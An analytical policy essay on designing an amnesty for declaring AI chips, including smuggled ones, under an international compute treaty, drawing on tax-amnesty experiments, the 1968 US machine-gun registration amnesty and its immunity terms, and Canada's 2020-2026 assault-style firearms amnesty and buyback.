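Alm, McKee and Beck (1990), in *Amazing Grace*, tested amnesties on economics students in Boulder, Colorado. According to Fonseca and Myles's *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*, students received an income in each of 25 rounds and chose how much to declare. The experimenters taxed declared income at 30 percent, then doubled the revenue and shared it equally among the group to imitate public services. There was a 4 percent chance of an audit, and the fine was twice the unpaid tax. Some groups got an amnesty after round 13. The instructions avoided words such as "audit", and the average student earned between $15 and $25.

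| Treatment | Income declared, rounds 1–13 | Income declared, rounds 14–25 |
|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | 53.2% | 58.5% |
| Surprise amnesty | 51.8% | 44.9% |
| Tougher enforcement, no amnesty | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| Tougher enforcement, surprise amnesty | 57.5% | 68.5% |
| Amnesty announced at the start but never given | 48.8% | 39.8% |
| Amnesty announced at the start and given | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Commitment to a single amnesty | 56.4% | 50.6% |

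Compliance fell after every amnesty that came without tougher enforcement. It rose most when the amnesty came with more audits and a doubled fine. (Fonseca and Myles print the new audit probability as 0.6, but compliance rose so little in the group without an amnesty that 0.06 is more likely.)

Differences of about six points between groups can arise by chance, because the first four groups played under identical rules until round 13 and their average compliance still ranged from 51.7 to 57.5 percent. Compared with the matching group without an amnesty, a surprise amnesty on its own lowered compliance by about 12 points, which is well above six. Adding an amnesty to tougher enforcement raised compliance by about 7 points, which is barely above it.

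Fonseca and Myles also report that expecting an amnesty lowered compliance beforehand, but their figures show little sign of it. The three groups that knew of an amnesty in advance declared about 54 percent of their income in the first 13 rounds, the same as the four groups that did not.

The experiment measured later honesty, not how many people used the amnesty, so for chips these results bear mainly on whether owners declare new purchases after an amnesty ends. They suggest that an amnesty without visible inspections may make owners less likely to declare those purchases.

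Other experiments in the survey concern q. In a 1992 study by Alm, McClelland and Schulze, students declared 20 percent of their income when there were no audits, 50 percent when the chance of an audit was 2 percent, and about 68 percent when it was 10 percent. The fine was 15 times the unpaid tax, so at a 2 percent chance, evading a dollar of tax was profitable because the expected fine was only 30 cents. Students still declared half their income, perhaps because some people overestimate small risks. If chip owners do the same, going from no inspections to a few would persuade more of them to declare than going from a few to many.

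A state might also keep its inspection rate vague, but the results of one experiment on this are too mixed to base a policy on. When Alm, Jackson and McKee told students only that the audit chance was either 2 or 6 percent, compliance rose from 26 to 48 percent in groups that got nothing back for their taxes, but fell from 56 to 52 percent in groups that shared a fund worth double the taxes they paid.

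Most of the subjects in this research were students, who have little experience of paying tax. Fonseca and Myles caution that the students' choices may reflect only the money at stake in the game.

### A field experiment with real debts

Better evidence on who accepts an amnesty comes from the Dominican Republic, where the tax authority offered one in 2020. People could clear a known tax debt by paying 70 percent of it, and undeclared debts by paying 3.5 percent of their average net revenue. *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with the authority, which randomly divided 125,450 debtors into five groups. One group received no message, one received a reminder of the amnesty, and three received the reminder with an added passage. The passage was an appeal to help the country through the pandemic, a warning that this was their last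 chance of such a discount, or a warning that unpaid tax could lead to prison.

Only 18 percent of the debtors who received no message joined. The reminder alone raised the share who joined by 1.0 percentage point, the appeal by 0.7, the last-chance warning by 1.1 and the prison warning by 1.4. Only the prison warning clearly raised the amount paid, by $491 per debtor, or about 25 percent. The amnesty recovered $263 million of the $5.2 billion owed, and the authority already knew about these debts.

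Undeclared debts are the closer parallel to chips that no authority has on record. Without a message, about 9 percent of debtors paid more than the authority knew they owed, which Gil and colleagues treat as a sign that they were clearing hidden debts. The prison warning raised that share by 0.8 percentage points and the extra amount paid by about 42 percent. Even so, more than 90 percent of debtors disclosed nothing new, though some of them had nothing to disclose.

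Large employers joined more often than small ones and responded more to warnings. Among taxpayers with more than 16 employees, 45 percent joined without any message and over half joined after the prison warning. The last-chance warning did almost as well, raising participation by about 5 points. Among those with one employee, 15 percent joined without a message, and no message had much effect on small taxpayers generally. Gil and colleagues suggest that large firms think punishment is more likely (a higher q in the formula) because the authority audits them more often. A chip treaty would have the same problem, since threats would work worst on the small laboratories and dealers the amnesty is meant for.

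Because every debtor could join the amnesty, the experiment measured the effect of the messages, not of the amnesty. Gil and colleagues found no drop in later tax payments, but their estimates are imprecise. They cite an Argentine experiment by Castro and Scartascini in which similar messages reduced later compliance. Shevlin, Thornock and Williams (2016), in *An Examination of Firms' Responses to Tax Forgiveness*, found that American companies avoided state income tax more aggressively when their home state granted amnesties.

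### Owners who do not make the comparison

The formula assumes that the owner knows the rule, acts as one person and would declare if the incentive were large enough. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a company that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. Similarly, a university that has never added up its departments' servers doesn't know whether the rule covers it. Fines and immunity won't influence an owner who doesn't know there is anything to declare.

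Writing to such owners may not be enough. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that 40 percent of Americans whom the tax service audits by mail never answer the letters. They also describe a survey in which most people audited by mail said they had not been audited. The small effect of the Dominican reminder suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle there, but those debtors already had accounts with the tax authority. Telephoning, as New Zealand's police did, is probably a better way to reach universities.

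Companies are a harder case, because the person who knows about the chips may not benefit from declaring them. If a purchasing manager bought smuggled servers without telling the board, the company would receive P, while the manager would face dismissal and perhaps prison. Immunity for the company would not protect him, and he may be the one who fills in the form. The immunity terms therefore have to cover employees as well as the firm.

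Employees can also make hiding riskier. If ten people know about a hidden cluster and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 26 percent, which alone is more than the q of 0.2 in the example. The draft agreement's whistleblower protections raise that figure without more inspections.

A front company that owns only the chips cannot pay F or S, so hiding is worth $1.9 million to it instead of $0.7 million. Declaring with full immunity is still worth $2.0 million, only $0.1 million more than hiding. To deter such a company, penalties have to apply to the people behind it.

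A laboratory whose own government wants its chips kept off the list can be nearly certain that nobody will look, so its q is close to zero. Hiding is then worth $2.4 million, and the laboratory would declare only for a payment of at least 96 percent of the chips' value. Immunity from its own government gives it no further reason to declare, since that government was not going to punish it.

Other owners will refuse on principle, because they object to the treaty or to any state register of computers. Moral feeling can also work in the state's favor. Fonseca and Myles describe an experiment in which Baldry offered the same payoffs as a tax decision and as a bet. In the betting version, every participant staked the maximum every time. In the tax version, people cheated in only 72 of 104 cases and declared nothing in only 40 of those. Some chip owners will likewise declare even when the formula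 favors hiding.

People are less willing to comply when they think the rules treat them unfairly. In a 1980 experiment by Spicer and Becker, all 57 students faced the same 40 percent tax rate. Those who believed others paid much less evaded 33 percent of their tax, while those who believed others paid much more evaded 12 percent. A small owner who resents having to move his chips while the largest data centers keep theirs in place may hide some that, according to the formula, he should declare.

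## Writing the immunity terms

An owner who fears punishment for an earlier offense needs to know exactly what an amnesty forgives. In 1968 the United States gave owners of unregistered machine guns and similar weapons 30 days to register them, with a written promise of immunity. The promise covered only individuals, so a chip law that copied it would not protect most chip owners, which are companies.

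### Why Congress had to offer immunity

The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxed machine guns, silencers, and short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and required owners to register them. It exempted owners who had followed its other rules when making, importing or acquiring a weapon, so the duty to register fell mostly on people who had broken those rules. They had to tell the Treasury where they lived, where they kept the weapon and whether they had a felony conviction. The Treasury could pass these details to state authorities, who could prosecute anyone whose weapon broke state law.

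In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to one for a man charged under federal law with possessing an unregistered weapon. He had argued that registering it would have meant confessing, and that the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. The Court left the law standing but held that anyone who properly claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege had a full defense to a charge of failing to register. The government had asked the Court to preserve the registration requirement by barring officials from using the information against registrants. The Court declined, leaving that to Congress.

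According to ATF's *National Firearms Act*, a history by the federal agency that now keeps the register, this decision left the 1934 Act "virtually unenforceable." On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Marchetti v. United States* that a gambler could, for the same reason, refuse to register for a federal gambling tax. The IRS stated in its 1969 annual report that *Marchetti* and a companion case had practically eliminated prosecutions over that tax, and it moved its agents to other work.

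A chip declaration might not have the same defect. The Court objected to the gun rule because its questions were aimed at a small group of likely offenders. A duty on everyone with more than 16 H100s would be more like an ordinary business return. A special form for owners of smuggled chips would resemble the rule in *Haynes*, so it would be safer to give every owner the same form. It also helps that owners wouldn't have to name the seller under MIRI's draft treaty, although an investigator may be able to trace the seller from a serial number.

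### What the 1968 law promised

The U.S. Congress' *Gun Control Act of 1968* (1968) followed *Haynes* by nine months. Its section 207 required anyone with an unregistered weapon of the listed types to register it between 2 November and 1 December. Registration made possession lawful under federal law. Possessing an unregistered weapon carried up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Section 207 also granted the immunity, in a single sentence that limited it in several ways.

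| Words in section 207 | What they covered | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| "natural person" | Individual owners | Companies and other organizations |
| "directly or indirectly" | The form and any evidence it led to | Evidence the police found independently |
| "against such person" | The person who registered | Whoever sold, stored or paid for the weapon |
| "any criminal proceeding" | Federal and state prosecutions | Civil lawsuits |
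| "prior or concurrent violation of law" | Any offense up to the time of registration | Later offenses |

A separate provision let prosecutors use a registration to prove that the registrant had lied, and the back of the registration form carried a warning about this.

Section 207, which set the terms of the 1968 machine gun amnesty, kept a registration from being used as evidence of a theft, but it did not forgive the theft or make the thief the gun's owner. Forgotten Weapons' *What You Didn't Know About the 1968 Machine Gun Amnesty*, a blog post that cites no source, makes the broader claim that the amnesty legalized guns stolen from military stores and let felons keep theirs.

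Congress also removed the duty to register for people who still held unregistered weapons after the window closed. This avoided another *Haynes* problem, because the law no longer required them to incriminate themselves. But an owner who first heard of the rule on 2 December had no way to comply. A chip treaty needs late declarations, so the duty to declare has to continue after the deadline. For individual owners in the United States, the immunity would have to continue too, or they could refuse to declare on the same grounds as Haynes.

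### The Supreme Court's review

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the new law in *United States v. Freed* (1971). Prosecutors had charged two people with possessing unregistered hand grenades, which California also banned. The defendants argued that registering under federal law would have exposed them to prosecution in California. All nine justices rejected the argument. Under the new law, the person transferring a weapon registers it, and the recipient supplies only a photograph and fingerprints, which the government cannot use to prove earlier offenses. The justices refused to extend this protection to future crimes because they thought doing so would shelter "a career of crime about to be launched."

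The case did not test the amnesty, because the defendants had received the grenades after the Act took effect. At oral argument, a justice asked about someone who had already held grenades for five years. The government's lawyer answered that this person had to come forward during the 30 days. He said the limits on using the registration made that requirement constitutional, but the Court did not have to decide whether he was right.

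In *United States v. Freed*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that prosecutors need not prove a defendant knew his hand grenades were unregistered, because hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades isn't innocent. In an earlier case, *Lambert v. California*, the Court had reversed the conviction of a felon who didn't know that Los Angeles required felons staying more than five days to register with the police. A university that doesn't know its departments' servers add up to a covered cluster is closer to the felon in Los Angeles than to the owner of a grenade. A chip law should probably require proof that the owner knew about the duty to declare.

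### How many weapons owners registered

Eric Larson, who campaigned for a second amnesty, wrote in 2000 that owners had registered about 65,000 weapons during the 30 days. In January 1971 the government told the Supreme Court that the register held more than 180,000 weapons, most of them belonging to law enforcement. The amnesty therefore supplied at most about 36 percent of the register.

Nobody knows what share of the unregistered weapons that was. Dan Shea, another campaigner, wrote in 2009 that ATF had estimated at the time of the amnesty that ten machine guns stayed unregistered for every one that owners registered. That would mean owners registered about 9 percent of them. The estimate is weak evidence, because Shea names no document and a large number of unregistered guns supports his case for another amnesty. He blames the low registration on poor publicity and distrust of the government.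 The Forgotten Weapons post likewise describes collectors who thought the amnesty was a trap or a first step toward confiscation.

The terms were generous, since owners kept their weapons and did not have to submit photographs or fingerprints. A chip treaty would offer less, because declared clusters would be monitored and small ones would have to move. But chips leave better records than a rifle a soldier brought home from war, so their owners have more reason to expect discovery.

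### Errors in the register

The number of amnesty weapons on the register fell to 57,223 in 1996, then rose to 57,238 in 1998. ATF had exempted some weapons as collector's items, which explains part of the fall. Larson suggests the increase of 15 may come from owners who produced valid papers for weapons missing from the register.

No outside body had examined these records until a House committee ordered an audit in 1997, according to Larson's *Congress Orders the First-Ever Independent Audit*. The Treasury's inspector general then reported that the data might not be accurate and estimated that more than 100,000 weapons were still registered to people who had died. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007) describes a register that had grown to 1.9 million weapons and a unit that had only 10 of its 16 authorized examiners.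 The office found that management and technical problems had limited ATF's ability to correct errors, and that staff had not entered information uniformly.

A missing record can make an honest owner look like a criminal. Possessing an unregistered weapon can now bring a prison sentence and a fine of up to $250,000, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General had received letters from citizens who feared being wrongly convicted. Errors in the records can also help guilty defendants. FOAC, a gun-rights group, quotes a 2005 memorandum from Congress's research service about a lawyer who advised defendants to demand the audit documents, because they might cast doubt on whether a weapon was unregistered.

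The 1968 law required owners to keep proof of registration. A chip law could go further by requiring the government to issue a dated receipt that lists every serial number and by treating that receipt as a complete defense. The receipt would matter most to owners of smuggled chips, who could face serious charges if the government lost their declaration.

### The unused power to hold another amnesty

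Section 207 also lets the Treasury Secretary open further amnesties of up to 90 days each, after publishing a notice. *Trump Administration Should Make Use of NFA Amnesty* (2024), an article from the gun-rights outlet AmmoLand, found no sign that Congress had repealed this power or that anyone had used it. However, Larson reports that ATF registered weapons for several years after 1968 without publishing the required notice, which the Treasury's inspector general thought might have been illegal. He adds that from 1994 the agency let owners register certain shotguns that it had newly classified as destructive devices.

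When Congress considered a new amnesty in 1999, ATF sent it a list of ten disadvantages. One was that felons and people whose states banned the weapons could register them. Larson replied that a new amnesty could exclude both groups. Supporters also dispute the view that a 1986 ban on new machine guns overrode officials' power to declare one. A chip law that only allows officials to reopen the window could also leave it closed, since they would be free to do nothing.

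### Barring the evidence or forgiving the offense

Use immunity keeps a declaration out of evidence, while transactional immunity rules out prosecution for the offense. Suppose a company declares 100 smuggled chips, and a month later a customs officer who has never seen the declaration finds the shipping papers. Prosecutors could still bring a smuggling case based on the papers under use immunity, but not under transactional immunity.

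Section 207 gave a strong form of use immunity that also covered leads. If a registration had led the police to a witness, prosecutors could not have used that witness's testimony against the registrant. In *Freed*, the Supreme Court did not say whether the Constitution requires more. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), it held that this form is enough to compel a person to testify, provided prosecutors can show their evidence came from an independent source.

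If use immunity worked perfectly, declaring would not change an owner's risk of prosecution for an earlier offense, so r would equal q. The smuggler with 100 chips would still declare, but declaring would be worth only $0.3 million more to him than hiding, compared with $1.3 million more under transactional immunity. If he thinks leaks would raise his risk of prosecution by more than 6 percentage points, he will hide.

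Leaks are likely, because many people would use a chip register. Inspectors would check it against buildings, each state would update it every 90 days, and the inspectorate would share it with Washington and Beijing. Within a year or two, prosecutors might struggle to prove that their evidence in any smuggling case did not derive from the register. Use immunity could then block almost as many prosecutions as transactional immunity while reassuring fewer owners.

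A reasonable compromise would be transactional immunity for offenses that nearly every holder of smuggled chips has committed, such as buying, importing and possessing them. Use immunity would cover related but more serious crimes, such as bribing a customs officer.

### Companies and their employees

The old registration rule at issue in *Haynes* applied to organizations as well as individuals, and an organization had to give the name and home address of an executive. The immunity Congress wrote in 1968 protected only individuals. The Constitution required no more than that, because American courts do not let companies claim the privilege against self-incrimination. A legislature could therefore order companies to declare their chips and then use the declarations to prosecute them.

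Whether to extend immunity to companies is a policy choice. The case against it is that large cloud operators will declare their chips anyway, so the state would forgive their export violations and get little in return. But small importers may doubt that the state would notice if they didn't declare, so the threat of punishment alone may not bring them forward. Even a large operator might leave out one batch of servers with suspicious paperwork if declaring it could lead to a fine. Limiting immunity to the offenses involved in acquiring and holding declared chips would partly address the objection, because the state could still punish a cloud company for anything else.

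The manager who signs the form needs his own immunity. On a plain reading, Section 207 of the 1968 act would not give it to him, because it covered information that an individual had to submit, and here the duty to submit would fall on the company. A chip law should name directors, employees and contractors as protected people. Their protection should also survive if the company loses its own. Otherwise, an honest employee could go to prison because a superior removed a line from the form.

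A purchasing manager who secretly bought smuggled servers may be the only person who knows where they are. Immunity from prosecution would give him a reason to disclose their location, and the company could still dismiss him.

### Offenses and lawsuits to cover

Smuggling a server from the United States to China through Malaysia can break several laws. The exporter may breach American export controls, the importer may make a false customs declaration and avoid import tax, and a front company between them may file false accounts. Immunity limited to export controls would leave the importer open to a tax case over the same server. The immunity clause should list each type of offense it covers. The state could still collect the unpaid tax without a penalty.

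The 1968 wording covered only criminal proceedings, but many punishments for companies aren't criminal. Export authorities can impose administrative fines or cut off a firm's access to American goods, which might hurt a cloud company more than a conviction. The wording also did not mention confiscation, although the same Act allowed the government to seize any weapon involved in a violation. If a smuggler had immunity from prosecution but lost the chips without payment, declaring them would be worth nothing to him. He would hide them instead, because hiding would still be worth the $0.7 million calculated earlier.

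Immunity terms also have to cover possession after the declaration. In a separate opinion in *Freed*, Justice Brennan called possession a continuing act. If holding smuggled chips is an offense, an owner whose immunity ends when he declares commits it again by keeping them. The law therefore has to make declared chips lawful to hold from then on, as registration did for guns. But it shouldn't authorize every use of them. A company that starts a prohibited training run the day after declaring its chips should get no protection for the run.

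**Civil suits** need a separate rule. A chipmaker might sue a buyer who broke its resale terms, and investors might sue a company that hid illegal purchases from them. The legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the declaration as evidence but leave their claims intact, so anyone with independent proof could still sue. Cancelling the claims would give owners more certainty, but private plaintiffs would lose the chance to recover their losses, and some might demand compensation from the state.

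Lenders may have the right to demand early repayment if a borrower breaks the law or moves the equipment that secures the loan. Declaring smuggled chips could reveal that the borrower broke the law, and sending them to a monitored site would mean moving the equipment. A company that depends on credit might hide its chips for this reason alone. The amnesty law could provide that neither declaring the chips nor moving them to the site counts as a default, and that the lender keeps its claim on them wherever they go.

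**Resellers** would be exposed by their customers' declarations, because immunity on the 1968 model protects only the person who files. If a dealer sold smuggled chips to 20 buyers, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of declaring, the chance that at least one would declare is 88 percent. The dealer could respond by paying buyers to keep quiet or by threatening them. Immunity for dealers who hand over complete sales records during the window would give him an alternative, and would give officials the names of all 20 buyers. Police would lose some cases against dealers, who may deserve punishment more than their customers do, so the offer could exclude dealers already under indictment.

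**Stolen chips** have a rightful owner who may want them back. An amnesty that made a thief or his customer the legal owner would launder stolen property, but a buyer who suspected the chips were stolen would not declare them if that meant losing them without payment. The state could leave ownership unchanged and promise only not to prosecute the person who declares. It could also pay a buyer who did not know about the theft. The treaty's inspectors need to know where the chips are, and they can record the location no matter who wins the ownership dispute.

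### Foreign prosecutors and the secrecy of the register

Congress could protect gun owners from state as well as federal prosecutors, and Justice Brennan thought the 1968 wording did so. But neither Congress nor China's legislature can stop the other country's prosecutors from using a declaration in their own courts. Holders and sellers of smuggled chips in China probably fear American law most, so their immunity has to come from the United States.

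The treaty could supply that promise. Each party would agree not to use another party's baseline declaration, directly or indirectly, to prosecute, fine or blacklist the people who declared. The United States would give up cases against people who broke its export controls in return for a count of chips it could not otherwise make. Countries outside the treaty would not be bound, so dealers there would still be at risk.

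Another option is to leave the manufacturers' serial numbers out of the shared register. The 1968 Act offers a precedent, since it had officials assign a number to any gun without one. Inspectors could attach a new tag to each chip, and the national authority would keep the original number under seal. This would make it harder for the American government to trace the seller, but also harder for the inspectorate to compare the declarations with chipmakers' shipment records. If the parties trust each other so little that owners need this protection, they will probably also want the inspectorate to be able to make that comparison.

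Domestic law has to state who may read the register. Before 1968, any state prosecutor could buy a certified list of people who had paid certain federal taxes, including the tax on gun dealers, for $1 per 100 words. Congress repealed that rule and limited the use of registrations as evidence, but the Court in *Freed* relied on the government's word that officials did not in practice give registrations to other law enforcement agencies. A company with chips worth millions of dollars would want stronger assurance than that. The law could make unauthorized disclosure a crime, exempt the register from public-records requests and require inspectors to log every search.

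### False declarations

Immunity should not protect lies, but the law has to distinguish them from mistakes. The 1968 Act punished a false entry only if the person knew it was false. The same test would protect a hospital that miscopies a serial number or mistakenly counts a broken server as working.

Some owners seem likely to lie in their declarations. An owner with 100 chips may declare 60 and hide 40. The simplest answer is to grant immunity only for the declared chips and to let prosecutors use the declaration as evidence that the owner left out the rest. An owner may also declare machines that do not work or do not exist, perhaps to conceal a sale. The replica servers described in the Super Micro indictment show that serial-number stickers are not enough to prevent this.

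Finally, someone who owns 150 chips may declare 200 and fill the gap with chips smuggled in after the window closes. If inspectors don't visit for a year, he can spend that year selling immunity for 50 smuggled chips. Inspectors should therefore see the declared chips soon after the window closes, starting with those of small owners whose purchases do not appear in any chipmaker's records.

### Whether to forgive smugglers

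Critics can object that an amnesty is unfair to owners who obeyed the law and encourages others to break it. These objections apply most strongly to chips that were unlawful before the treaty.

The argument for covering smuggled chips is that officials are least likely to find them by other means, because their sellers have falsified the records that would normally reveal them. An amnesty that excluded these chips would leave out the owners with the most reason to hide and, on Epoch AI's central estimates, about a third of China's computing capacity.

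The reply is persuasive only if owners of smuggled chips would come forward. The 1968 amnesty is weak evidence on this, since it registered tens of thousands of illegally held weapons but perhaps only one machine gun in eleven. If few smugglers respond to a chip amnesty, the state will have excused some offenders and still have an incomplete list. But it will have lost little if it would never have caught those offenders anyway.

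Several limits would reduce the unfairness without driving away most owners. The state could charge a fee and require smuggled chips to be moved to monitored sites, so that smugglers do not get better terms than lawful owners. It could exclude people whom prosecutors have already charged, since the government already knows about their chips. To discourage new smuggling, it could limit the amnesty to chips acquired before the government first announced it. Shea proposed a similar limit for guns, covering only those that owners could have registered in 1968.

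A cutoff date would be easier to enforce for chips than for guns, because a chipmaker can tell from the serial number when it made and shipped a chip. Officials could reject any chip made after the cutoff. But the serial number does not show when a chip crossed a border, so a buyer could smuggle in older chips after the announcement and claim to have had them all along. Officials would have to ask for evidence of when the owner got the chips, such as a power bill or server logs, which smugglers might forge and honest owners might not have kept.

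## Choosing how long the window stays open

Even an owner who trusts the immunity terms needs time to hear about the amnesty, count his chips and perhaps consult a lawyer. The United States gave machine-gun owners 30 days in 1968, and Australia's gun buyback in the 1990s lasted 12 months. Canada's recent ban on certain rifles is more useful for choosing a length, because the government published running totals and set two deadlines. It has postponed the deadline for avoiding prosecution four times but kept to the deadline for claiming payment.

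### Canada's amnesty, 2020 to 2026

On 1 May 2020, after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the Canadian cabinet banned about 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms and gave existing owners a two-year amnesty from prosecution for possessing them. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Order Declaring an Amnesty Period (2020)* (2022), an official government notice, describes the terms. Owners could keep their guns but not sell them, and only people hunting for food or exercising Indigenous rights could still use them. To comply with the ban, an owner had to hand the gun to the police, export it or have a business disable it permanently. The government also promised to buy the guns, but individuals could not claim any money until a small trial began in the autumn of 2025.

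The promise gave owners a good reason to wait. According to Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Order Declaring an Amnesty Period (2020)* (2023), the ban covered about 150,000 guns, including 110,292 that owners had to register. After three and a half years, owners had turned in about 1,200 of the registered guns, or 1 percent, even though officials had a record of who owned them.

The cabinet banned more models in December 2024 and March 2025, bringing the total to about 2,500, and gave each group its own amnesty. The 2020 amnesty was supposed to end on 30 April 2022.

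| Date of extension | New end date | Main reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 30 October 2023 | Gaps in the amnesty's coverage, and more time to comply |
| October 2023 | 30 October 2025 | Owners had disposed of very few guns |
| October 2025 | 30 October 2026 | New ways to hand in guns, and one end date for all three amnesties |
| June 2026 | 90 days after the last of four Supreme Court appeals ends | Owners should not face prosecution while the court considers the ban |

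The first extension corrected mistakes discovered only after the amnesty had started. To qualify, the owner of a restricted gun needed a registration certificate dated before the ban, which left out about 1,850 purchases that officials were still processing. The amnesty protected owners who took guns to be disabled, but it did not clearly protect the businesses that disabled them. The government took 22 months to correct these errors.

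A chip amnesty that lasted less than 120 days would end before anyone could amend it, so officials would have to look for gaps beforehand by testing the form and the immunity terms on real owners. The rules might not cover, for example, a university whose servers are still in transit when the treaty takes effect, or a haulage firm that moves smuggled chips to a monitored site.

Canada tested its gun compensation program in a six-week pilot in one area with few gun owners, and officials collected 25 guns. The Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot* lists the lessons, including that the website was confusing and that there was too little time between the announcement and the deadline. The government promised a much longer period for the national program.

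### What ten weeks of declarations show

Canada's national window for individual gun owners opened on 19 January 2026 and closed 71 days later, on 31 March. The government arranged to notify every licensed gun owner on the opening day and offered between C$150 and more than C$10,000 per gun, depending on the model (Government of Canada, 2026).

Gun owners in Canada had declared 22,251 firearms after a week, according to CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 22,000 firearms reported in first week* (2026), and 57,440 by 27 March, according to the Toronto news channel CP24 (2026). The figures in the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) add up to about 67,640 when the declaration period closed.

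| Period | Guns declared | Share of total | Guns per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 22,251 | 33% | about 3,200 |
| Next 60 days | 35,189 | 52% | about 590 |
| Last four days | about 10,200 | 15% | about 2,550 |

The first week was probably so busy because owners had known about the ban for nearly six years and many had already decided to sell. Chip owners would not have that long to decide. The rush at the end would probably have happened whenever the deadline fell, since some people always leave forms until the last few days.

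Most of the declarations that a longer window adds therefore come in the quiet period between the first week and the last four days. Suppose the first week and the last four days bring in the same number of guns whatever the window's length, and each day between them brings in 590. A 30-day window would have produced about 43,500 declarations, or 64 percent of the actual total, and a 120-day window about 96,000. If the daily number fell as the weeks passed, as it probably did, the 30-day estimate is too low and the 120-day estimate is too high.

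About 5,500 people declared guns in the final four days, an average of 1.9 each, compared with 1.8 for those who came earlier. If the latecomers had owned very few guns, the government could have closed the window sooner and missed few of them.

This evidence has an important limit for chips, because the March deadline applied only to payment. An owner who ignored it kept his protection from prosecution until at least October, so anyone who hoped to keep his gun had no reason to declare it. The Supreme Court of Canada gave such owners more hope on 19 March, when it agreed to hear a challenge to the ban. The published totals are too far apart to show whether that news discouraged anyone from declaring, though it clearly did not prevent the rush at the end.

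### How complete the declarations were

The total for individuals later rose to 68,793, because officials finished handling cases that owners had opened before the deadline. News outlets usually compared the result with 136,000, the number of guns the budget of C$248.6 million would pay for. The comparison therefore shows how much of the money owners had asked for, although CKPG Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026), for example, described the result as about half of what the government had expected.

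A better comparison is with the number of banned guns that individuals owned. Juno News, an outlet that opposes the program, reports in *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock* (2026) that the government gave Parliament an estimate of 166,555. On that estimate, owners declared 41 percent of their banned guns. An earlier official estimate of 125,000 to 175,000 would put the rate between 39 and 55 percent.

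Even these estimates may be badly wrong, as the one for businesses was. The government estimated that individuals and businesses had about 180,000 banned guns in total, which leaves about 13,400 for businesses after subtracting the individuals' share. The Government of Canada's *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2025) reports 12,195 claims from businesses in a first phase that ended in April 2025, or 91 percent of the estimate for businesses. An official could reasonably have concluded that the collection from businesses was nearly complete.

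The government then opened a second phase, from 23 April to 4 June 2026. Businesses claimed compensation for more than 61,900 further guns in those six weeks, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Claims for both phases came to more than five times the government's estimate for all the bans together. Part of the increase may be due to models banned in 2024 and 2025, which the first phase did not cover, and officials may reject some claims, but neither explains why the estimate was so low.

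The speed of that second phase suggests that businesses need less time than individuals, since they keep stock lists and have staff to fill in forms. But gun shops could no longer sell these rifles in Canada, so they probably wouldn't get a better offer than the government's. A cloud company would have more reason to delay, because its chips earn money every day.

More time helps only some owners. CP24 quoted an Ontario gun dealer who estimated that the average owner of these rifles was over 65 and who took dozens of calls a day from people struggling with the website. They might have managed with a few more weeks or a mailed paper form. Alberta and Saskatchewan refused to take part in the buyback, and CP24 reported that more than 4,000 applicants there would not be paid. The federal government later stated that everyone who had declared would receive compensation once officials had checked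 the guns. A longer window would not have helped an Alberta owner who doubted that.

The government expected to finish collecting the guns by October 2026 and planned to publish final totals afterward. On 25 November, CityNews' *Gun control advocacy groups say Carney Liberals haven't fulfilled firearm commitments* (2026) reported that the number collected was still unknown. The best clue is a government payment record. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* (2026), from another outlet hostile to the ban, found an entry of C$58.4 million for individuals at the end of September. At the budget's implied average price of about C$1,830 a gun, that would have paid for roughly 32,000 guns, just under half of those declared.

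### Extensions and pending lawsuits

On 1 April 2026, the Government of Canada was still warning in *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026) that anyone with a banned gun after 30 October could lose their license and face criminal charges. Nine weeks later it postponed that date. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, a gun lobby that brought one of the appeals, had been ready to ask a court for a postponement. On 30 October the coalition reminded owners that they could let the old deadline pass "without worry" (Wilson, *REMINDER*, 2026).

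The Supreme Court of Canada heard the appeals in *Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, et al. v. Attorney General of Canada* on 9 and 10 November and reserved its decision, according to the docket. The government expects a ruling in 2027. If the ban survives, an amnesty originally set for two years will have lasted about seven.

Canada has no comparison group, so its experience can't show whether the extensions caused the low number of declarations. During the first years, owners were waiting for the money as much as for another extension. The payment deadline is slightly better evidence. The government had said this was the only chance to get paid, and it did not reopen the payment offer when it extended the amnesty. Owners hurried to meet the deadline.

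In the Dominican tax experiment, however, a last-chance warning worked barely better than a plain reminder, except among large employers. A believable deadline may therefore matter less to small owners than the Canadian rush suggests.

The government reasonably argued that without the June extension, an owner would have had to destroy a gun that the court might soon declare legal, or keep it and risk prosecution. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Declaring an Amnesty Period* (2026) adds that the 90 days after the ruling would give owners time to comply if the ban stands.

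That argument is much weaker for a declaration, because a court can order the government to erase a register entry but cannot restore a melted-down rifle. A chip law could therefore keep the duty to declare in force while lawsuits continue, and postpone only the duty to move or surrender the chips. Some owners would object that officials cannot forget what they have read. A judge could seal the plaintiffs' declarations until the case ends, but the inspectorate would then lack those declarations, and other governments might suspect the state of colluding in the lawsuit to hide chips.

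A longer window would not solve the problem, because the courts are too slow. The first challenges to Canada's gun ban were filed in 2020. The Federal Court rejected them in October 2023, the appeal court did the same in April 2025, and the Supreme Court took up the case in 2026. A chip treaty that waited for a similar case to end would miss its 120-day deadline by several years.

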